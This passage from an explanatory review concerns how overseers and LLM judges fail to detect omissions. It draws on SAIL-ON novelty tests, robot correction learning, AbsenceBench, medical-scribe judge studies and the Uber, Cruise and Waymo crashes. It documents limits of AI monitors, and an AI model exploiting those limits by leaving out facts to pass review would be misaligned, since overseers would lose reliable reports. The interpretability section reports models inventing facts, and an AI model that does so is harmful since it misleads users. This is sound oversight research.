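SAIL-ON, the US defence programme on novelty, scored agents on whether they noticed a change and how they performed after it. According to Doctor and colleagues, it focused on novelties that violate an assumption in an agent's model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, uses two of the programme's detection measures: the percentage of trials with a correct detection and the average number of tasks an agent needs to report a novelty. The best possible score on the second measure is 1, so even a perfect agent encounters the novelty in one task before its report counts.

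The most informative results come from Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that an independent evaluator tested alongside other teams' agents. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, and the evaluator introduced a novelty in one game and kept it in all later games. The evaluator's labels appear to match the programme's division of novelties into new classes, attributes and representations. Each category has three difficulty levels, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) attributes to the programme's research teams.

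| Novelty | Detected | Best rival's detection | Games won | Best rival's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
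| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

Detection and good play were only loosely related. The agent detected 32% of the hard representation novelties but won 82% of its games, more than it won without novelty. It detected 48% of the hard class novelties but won 29% of its games. No rival detected more than 24% of those novelties, yet one won 43% of its games. The results don't report false alarms separately, so they don't show how often an operator would have been called unnecessarily.

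None of these columns measures whether the agent could say what had changed. A military scenario from the same programme, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), scores that separately. An agent gets 0.5 if it detects a novelty but characterizes it only well enough to justify aborting the mission, and 1 if it characterizes the novelty successfully and completes the mission. An overseer that stopped the warehouse robots because of an unexplained 2 kW would get 0.5 on this scale.

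### Corrections that a robot cannot explain

People's actions can also reveal what a model lacks. If a person pushes a robot's arm aside for no reason the robot can represent, the push is a kind of residual. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates whether any of its known features explains what a person does. A feature is a measurable quantity that a person might care about, such as a cup's distance from a laptop.

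The robot assumes that people choose movements with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of the known features. If β is large, the person nearly always picks the lowest-cost movement, and if β is zero, they move at random. The robot estimates β along with the weights. If a person's movements look almost random under every possible set of weights, the robot has probably left out what the person cares about. Standard methods fix β in advance and only compare the listed hypotheses with one another.

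For a push, the estimate is

β = *k* / (2λ(|*u*|² − |*u**|²))

where *u* is the actual push, *u** is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, *k* is the number of joints and λ is the weight on effort. Take seven joints and λ = 1. A push of strength 5 that could have been 4.9 gives β of about 3.5, so the known features explain it well. If a push of strength 1 would have had the same effect on the known features, β is about 0.15, and most of the person's effort went into something the robot doesn't represent.

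Twelve people used a robot arm to demonstrate how to carry a cup. The robot had features for efficient movement, the table and the laptop, but none for the person's body. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct explanation. When they kept it away from their own bodies, confidence was low for every explanation.

The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. This is the same problem as the 2.2 kW refit. Bobu and colleagues expect it to get worse as robots gain more features, because almost any single movement will have several possible explanations, and the robot will need many varied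 examples to rule out the wrong ones.

In a further study, twelve other people corrected the arm while it moved. When the robot had the relevant feature, estimating β did not significantly affect how well it learned. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced its errors, because the robot mostly ignored corrections that its features couldn't account for instead of changing an unrelated weight. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

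A robot that ignores corrections about a hazard it can't represent avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn to avoid the hazard. Someone could keep pushing its arm away with no lasting effect. It is safer for an overseer to stop and ask for clarification, which Bobu and colleagues also suggest.

### Letting a person fill the gap

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, added a step in which the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away several times. Each position should have a lower feature value than every earlier one in the same movement, so a movement with 20 recorded positions gives 190 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot then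 adds the feature to its model and reinterprets the original correction.

The robot detects that something is missing but relies on the person to identify it, since the method assumes that people know what they were trying to correct. The person must also teach the robot the missing feature. When *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared this approach with others, a simulated person gave it ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature.

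A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a correction that has several explanations. Dragging its arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's movement unchanged while a person moves objects in the scene, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their learning models could tell from arm movements that the laptop was what mattered. One model learned this almost correctly from scene edits. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would choose informative edits.

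The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asks about particular features that vary widely between demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot reports uncertainty about the laptop and requests new demonstrations. In a study with twelve people, requests that named the feature improved what the robot learned, while requests without an explanation made it slightly worse on average. However, the researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature, and the robot can only choose from a list it already has, so the method can find neglected features in its model but cannot detect missing ones.

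Language models can now do much of the repair. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system in which a person types a complaint, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it, then broadens features that are too specific and removes irrelevant ones. On seven simulated navigation tasks, the system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored 0.69 on the task that needed all three kinds of edit. But the system relied on a person to notice the problem, and the user study made this easier by showing its twelve participants the correct path alongside the robot's.

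Some corrections can't express what is missing. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) studies a system that turns a person's feedback into a fixed adjustment to a robot's movements. More than 70% of the instructions that failed lacked a target or a plan, and such an adjustment can't make the robot pick up the other bowl. More feedback doesn't help, because the system can't represent the missing information.

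### Entities that leave no residual

Some entities, such as the robot on its own battery, don't affect the power meter at all. Others affect it by less than the noise. A device that draws 0.1 kW shifts a reading by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Averaging 400 readings would reduce the noise enough to make that shift four standard deviations, provided the errors are independent and the model's prediction is off by much less than 0.1 kW.

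An entity that was present throughout training is harder to find, because the model has adjusted to it. Suppose the unlisted eleventh robot was running while engineers calibrated the warehouse model. They would have set the power draw to 2.2 kW for each of the ten listed robots, and the predictions would match the meter until the eleventh robot left. The meter would then read 20 kW against a prediction of 22 kW, and the overseer would look for a fault in one of the ten listed robots.

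A learned world model can even predict the effects of something it doesn't represent as a separate thing. If a drone recharges at noon every day during training, the model will learn that power use rises at noon. Its predictions will be right every day, so the overseer will have no reason to suspect a drone. Similarly, the invisible cars in *Freeway* set off an alarm because the agent had learned from pictures with visible ones. If the cars had been invisible from the start, the agent would have had no disappearance to detect.

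The detectors in these experiments treat whatever happened in training, or in the first 300 steps, as normal. More data of the same kind only makes an entity that is always present look more normal. To detect such an entity, the overseer needs a change in conditions that affects listed and unlisted entities differently, such as switching off five robots, or information that wasn't used in calibration, such as a count by a technician who walks round the building.

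## Experiments on language models that check for omissions

Much of what an AI overseer watches is text. Developers now use language models to flag problems in other systems' work, such as an agent's proposed actions, a code change or a medical note. They call a model in this role an LLM (large language model) judge.

A judge can compare a false statement in the work with the evidence, but an omission leaves no statement to compare. Suppose a warehouse agent writes an incident report that correctly gives R7's position, the time and the damage, but leaves out that a person was standing in the aisle. A judge that checks each sentence against the camera log will approve the report, because every sentence in it is true.

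### Lines missing from a copy

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on a very simple version of this task. Each prompt contained a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and the model had to list what was missing. The 4,302 test items were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short conventional program could have found every deletion by comparing the two versions.

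The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists twelve, of which eight are actually missing, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 73%. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for five of the models.

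| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

For comparison, Fu and colleagues also inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems and code changes. Three models found the insertions with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86% in code. On deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% in poems and 29% to 36% in code. Some of this difference may be due to style, since a sentence from Harry Potter is conspicuous in code.

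The researchers think language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model look up relevant parts of its input. Attention works by matching a "key" for each piece of text, and a deleted line has no key to match. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama-4-Maverick.

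This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal how many gaps there are and where. The markers didn't remove all of the difficulty, since even with them Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored only 64.9 on code changes.

Models also did worse when a smaller share of the lines was missing, which matters for an overseer looking for a single omission. Part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, because the same number of wrong guesses lowers the score more when there are fewer missing lines to find.

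### Newer scores on the same test

Much better models have since replaced these. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a standard format for describing benchmarks, reports a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. The model scored 45 on code changes with the original instructions and 23 with a more generic prompt.

The low code scores came from false alarms. With the original instructions, the model listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed an average of 13.1 lines per code change when only 3.8 were missing. With the generic prompt, it listed 26.1.

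Claude 4 Sonnet is several generations old, and the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks Gemini-2.5-flash first. Finding a line deleted from a poem is no longer hard for a good model that also has the original. Fu and colleagues cautioned that solving their benchmark wouldn't prove that a model can handle omissions in general. An overseer seldom has a complete version of the document it is checking, so it usually has to work out from other evidence what the document should contain.

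### Facts missing from medical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task on the kind of notes that AI scribes draft for doctors by listening to medical consultations. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note.

The researchers needed notes with a known gap. They listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to match the list, and then made a flawed copy by changing one thing. The repair was necessary because all 98 existing clinician notes that they audited differed materially from their transcripts. In the resulting 500 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact in 298 and had an added or altered one in 202.

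Deleting a fact completely was difficult because the notes repeat information, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. The researchers therefore also included pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

They tested eight judge designs, made by combining three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
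- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the chance that a judge scores a flawed note lower than the matching note without the flaw. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Across the eight designs, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows results for four of the designs.

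| What the judge checked, and how | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, 0–10, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, 0–10, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

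Judges unsurprisingly did badly on omissions when they weren't asked to look for any. But even the four designs that included a request for missing information reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice, a judge is given one note, with no second version to compare it with, so the last two columns matter more. The design that flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions also flagged almost a third of the sound ones, and a doctor would soon learn to ignore a tool with that many false alarms.

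These results come from one family of models. Fox and colleagues also tried two of the designs with a Gemini model, and both were still worse at detecting omissions (discrimination of 0.55 and 0.68) than added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96). The better design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of sound notes, so the ability to judge a single note depends on the model.

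Physicians don't seem to have this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The comparison is only suggestive, because the task and texts were different and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on the notes from their own study. The results also give no reason to think that a human reviewer would catch most omissions.

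### Asking in a different way

Adding completeness to the judge's instructions, asking it for a score, and asking it eight times each made it slightly better at telling notes with omissions from sound ones. But these changes mostly affected how readily it flagged any note, sound or not, as moving an alarm threshold would.

The researchers also varied the prompt of a judge they run in production, which originally included a line stating that omissions were not errors. With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of notes with omissions. Deleting the line reduced this to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions, so the added instruction helped, but not enough to make the judge usable.

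Finally, the researchers used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt raised discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it. It then did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on 47 consultations that GEPA had never used, so the improvement was probably noise.

### Listing the facts first

Two methods worked better. Both replace the question "is anything missing?" with many questions such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", which give the judge something definite to look for.

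One method is a pipeline of separate calls to language models:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39.
2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other method does the listing and checking in a single prompt. GEPA had written this prompt in an early search, where it seemed of little use because the judge was limited to a short answer with no reasoning and had no room to carry out the instructions. When Fox and colleagues ran the same prompt with reasoning, the judge nearly always gave sound notes 10 out of 10, so they could flag any note that scored lower.

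| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged | Cost per note | What the alarm contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | the missing fact and its importance |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | a score below 10 |

If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, at these rates the pipeline would catch about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms. The single prompt would catch 37 and raise 56 false alarms. Both improve on the ordinary judges but still miss most omissions.

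The pipeline's detection rate depends heavily on how it combines its answers. On the held-out consultations, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions. Flagging notes that contained too small a share of the listed facts caught 7.6% using the same answers, with false alarms at 2.1%. One missing fact out of 38 lowers that share by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between notes.

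A further experiment separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. An ordinary judge had a discrimination of 0.570 on omissions in the held-out pairs. Giving it the pipeline's list, but still asking for a single score, raised this to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786, so the list alone accounts for about a third of the gain. With reasoning, the ordinary judge reached 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it.

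The pipeline might be good at finding only these particular omissions, because it resembles the procedure that built the test. Both list facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder listing method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which had reached which verdict. The physician sided with the pipeline every time. This is modest support, because there were only ten notes and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

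### What these methods still miss

Both methods usually missed a fact's removal when it was still restated elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. In one example, a finding is missing from the examination section but still appears in the doctor's conclusion. Less information is lost in such cases, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will miss the finding. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

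The pipeline was also poor at detecting added or altered content. Its discrimination was only 0.661 when the researchers ranked notes by the share of listed facts present, because an invented symptom doesn't remove any true facts. The single prompt scored 0.978. Anyone who uses the pipeline therefore also needs an ordinary judge.

Real notes were harder to judge than constructed ones. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed, but real notes also leave out many facts from the transcript, sometimes for good reason. After the researchers lowered the prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of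 5.2%.

Even so, the pipeline's alarms were informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission and correctly named the missing fact in 34 of those. When an alarm names the missing fact, a doctor can check it in seconds.

### Checking a list and writing one

The pipeline can only check facts on its own list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that language models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the whole list.

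In the simplest test, a model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit the rule, without reasoning first. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had an F1 of 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing. The largest model in that family, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 and 0.48. With whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", judging was nearly perfect, but listing reached only 0.66 to 0.79.

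When Chen and colleagues asked three of the models to write the rule as a short program and ran that program on the words, F1 was at least 0.978. The models could express the rule correctly and failed only when they had to apply it to every word while writing out the answer in a single pass.

Listing can be more reliable than this. Fox and colleagues checked their method of extracting facts against lists that people had written for the same consultations, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts. Working through a transcript is much easier for a model than writing a complete list in a single attempt.

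### Reviewing a list that is too short

Chen and colleagues also tested models on reviewing other lists. They took 240 sets of words with a shared meaning from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. In one version they added two wrong words to each set, and in another they removed two right ones. The models could delete or add words.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Ratio | Needless additions per correct set |
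|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest did better partly by adding many more words, most of them wrong according to WordNet. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of those additions may have been right.

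To avoid that problem, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on the 15-word lists, where the rule determines the right answer in every case. The model caught 94% of wrong words and restored 64% of missing ones, but it also deleted words from 64% of correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting those rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure was not clearly different from zero. The ratio of six or seven is therefore specific to small models, but GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, was also worse at handling omissions.

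Chen and colleagues explain why this weakness is hard to remove. Their argument would apply to a warehouse register that lists robots R1 to R10, checked by a reviewer that can ask about any robot it can name and always receives a correct answer. If R10 isn't in the building, one question reveals the mistake. If R11 is in the building but not in the register, the reviewer has to think of R11 before it can ask about it, because the answers about R1 to R10 are the same whether or not R11 is there.

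The reviewer could tell from a count at the gate that the register is one robot short, but couldn't correct it without knowing which robot is missing.

By this argument, if each round of review mainly removes wrong entries, the list becomes more precise but no more complete, and omissions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues describe a deployed system with 43,227 scored items in which omissions outnumbered other errors in the model-written answer keys by about ten to one. That evidence is weaker than their experiments because a language model judged which answers were right.

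Asking the same model again doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers pooled ten varied attempts at each list and had the model check every word. The pools contained at most 55% of the right words, and the model was bad at filtering out its own wrong suggestions. The final lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

### When reasoning is enough

Reasoning removed most of the gap between judging and listing scores on the 15-word test. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from 0.08 to 0.035. Reasoning lets a model go through the words one by one before it answers, which the successful prompt in the medical study also instructed the judge to do.

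The benefit of reasoning was less reliable where no short rule defined the right answers. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do. Good tests accept every correct program, but the models' tests rejected many, often because a model had worked out the wrong expected output. The researchers compared how well a model's tests separated correct programs from incorrect ones with how well the same model did when judging the programs directly. Reasoning cut the gap in F1 from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not narrow it for GPT-5.1.

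Models have improved since these experiments, and better ones will probably go through long lists more reliably. But however carefully a model reads a list of 15 words, it can only find words that are on the list.

### Where the missing item comes from

In every successful repair, the missing item was somewhere in the judge's input. The complete poem contained the deleted lines, and the transcript contained the allergy that the note left out. If the patient had never mentioned the allergy and the doctor had never asked, it would be in neither document, and the pipeline would mark the note as complete.

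An overseer could use the same method on the incident report about R7. It would list the people and robots in the camera log and check whether the report mentions each one. If the camera never showed the person in the aisle, the list wouldn't include that person. The overseer would do even worse if it took its list from the report itself, because the report would mention every item on the list.

The designer of the oversight system therefore has to find a list from a source that doesn't share the report's omissions.

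Other news coverage sometimes contains the facts that an article omits. Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, built a detector for articles that mislead by leaving out facts. In their example, an article describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters but omits that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. The detector finds mainstream reports from the preceding seven days. A language model compares each sentence of the article with each report and writes a short phrase describing a fact found only in the report. A classifier then uses these phrases to decide whether the article is misinformation.

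The method beat the best earlier detector of this kind by 2.6 F1 points in English and 2.8 in Chinese. These scores measure whether the detector labelled articles correctly, not whether it named the right missing facts. The method also can't recover a fact that no other outlet reported.

### Names that a model doesn't recognise

A language model also has knowledge from its training, and it can sometimes detect when a name is outside it. In work presented in 2025, Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined the internal activity of Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They found some patterns that became active for known films, cities and athletes, and others for unknown ones. Strengthening an "unknown" pattern made the model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening a "known" pattern made it invent facts about people who didn't exist.

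Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By default, the model tended to reply that it couldn't answer, as it did when given an invented name. A familiar name suppressed this default. The mechanism failed when a name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one that he had not written.

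These results are evidence that a model can represent its own ignorance of an entity, as the logics of unawareness allow. The models tested are now old, but their age doesn't affect the main limitation for an overseer, which is that the researchers supplied the name in both studies. An overseer might notice that it has no information about R11 if a warehouse log mentions it, and could confirm this by searching its register. If the log leaves R11 out, the overseer has no unfamiliar name to notice.

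## Failures and discoveries in deployed systems

In most experiments so far, researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. When a deployed system fails, investigators have to use recorded data to work out what its model left out. Self-driving cars provide the best records because they log what their sensors received, how the software labelled it and what the car did next.

Much like an overseer, a self-driving car watches the street through a model and can intervene by braking or steering. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) call city traffic "open" because new classes, properties and behaviours can appear in it without notice.

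### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's system reported no sensor failure. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never worked out where she was going. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following a lane. Three rules caused trouble:

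- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

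| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
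| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was moving across the road the whole time, so her next position would have contradicted any prediction that she was stationary. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to compare its prediction with her actual movement.

The model included "pedestrian" as a class but did not account for one way pedestrians behave. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

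The software also had a label for unknown objects, which is what the detectors tested on image benchmarks are designed to provide. The label didn't help here because the software treated anything unknown as stationary.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and it relied on the human operator to take over. The software began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from the car's speed of 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, which the car would cover in a little over two seconds at that speed. So the software could still have begun a full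 stop more than three seconds after it first detected her.

The gap in the model was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Uber, the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That is good evidence that Uber fixed this gap, but little evidence of how the software would handle other behaviour its engineers hadn't thought of.

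### The pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), combines their findings into a single timeline.

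Unlike Uber's car, the robotaxi had correctly classified and tracked the pedestrian as she crossed the road. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software had both in its model but didn't consider that they might collide.

After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before impact because the software had detected "occupied space" ahead, though it had not reliably identified what was there. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman argues that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Stopping in that distance from 18.4 mph would have required a deceleration of about 5 metres per second squared, plus some allowance for delay.

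The next error concerned where she was:

1. To choose a response to the collision, the software needed to know which side of the car had been hit, and it used the tracking data from just before impact.
2. The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Only her raised leg was in view, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.
3. It therefore recorded a side collision. For that it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.
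4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so it looked for another place to stop.

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second before moving off. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them, so its model had no entry for her while the car was dragging her.

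The discrepancy appeared in the wheels' motion. About 3.8 seconds after impact, the resistance of her body triggered the traction control. The left rear wheel's rotation then stopped matching the others, and at 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", a mode meant for malfunctions. The car came to rest three seconds later. Without that mode change, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software had detected that something was wrong and stopped the car, although it had no representation of the cause.

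A better detector of unknown objects would not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as if it were a person, including anything it couldn't classify. Exponent therefore ruled out the software's intermittent classification of her as a cause of the car's movement and blamed its inaccurate record of her position.

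Koopman emphasises that the car had recently tracked a person who was hit a few feet away and then vanished from its data. He argues that this history should have been enough to keep the car still until a remote operator approved further movement. Such a check requires only a rule that a tracked person still exists after the sensors lose them, not a new kind of object in the model.

### What Cruise's staff knew

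For several hours, Cruise's managers had a similar gap in their understanding of the crash. According to interview notes, one remote operator could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over, but Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either operator to confirm this. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car.

Yet Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence, apart from the contractor's photographs and videos, that any employee knew of the dragging that night. The early video that managers discussed ended before the car pulled over. A full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after all the car's other data had uploaded. The managers were concentrating on press reports that blamed the robotaxi and omitted the Nissan, and the early video was enough for that purpose.

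### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In 2026 cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first six cases, in Phoenix in April, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to the report, the cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May another seven cars drove between cones into construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area.

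Only the Phoenix events are clear evidence of a gap in the model. Waymo attributed what happened in the Bay Area to wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the zone but drove in to avoid another hazard, the error was in its priorities rather than its model.

The cars had maps and could detect cones, so in Phoenix their model most likely included closures as a category but lacked the particular ramp closure they encountered that night. In response, Waymo introduced software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures, which gave it information that didn't depend on the car reading a sign.

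Waymo returned to the freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a second recall notice that describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Eight events occurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software again. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked closed by cones.

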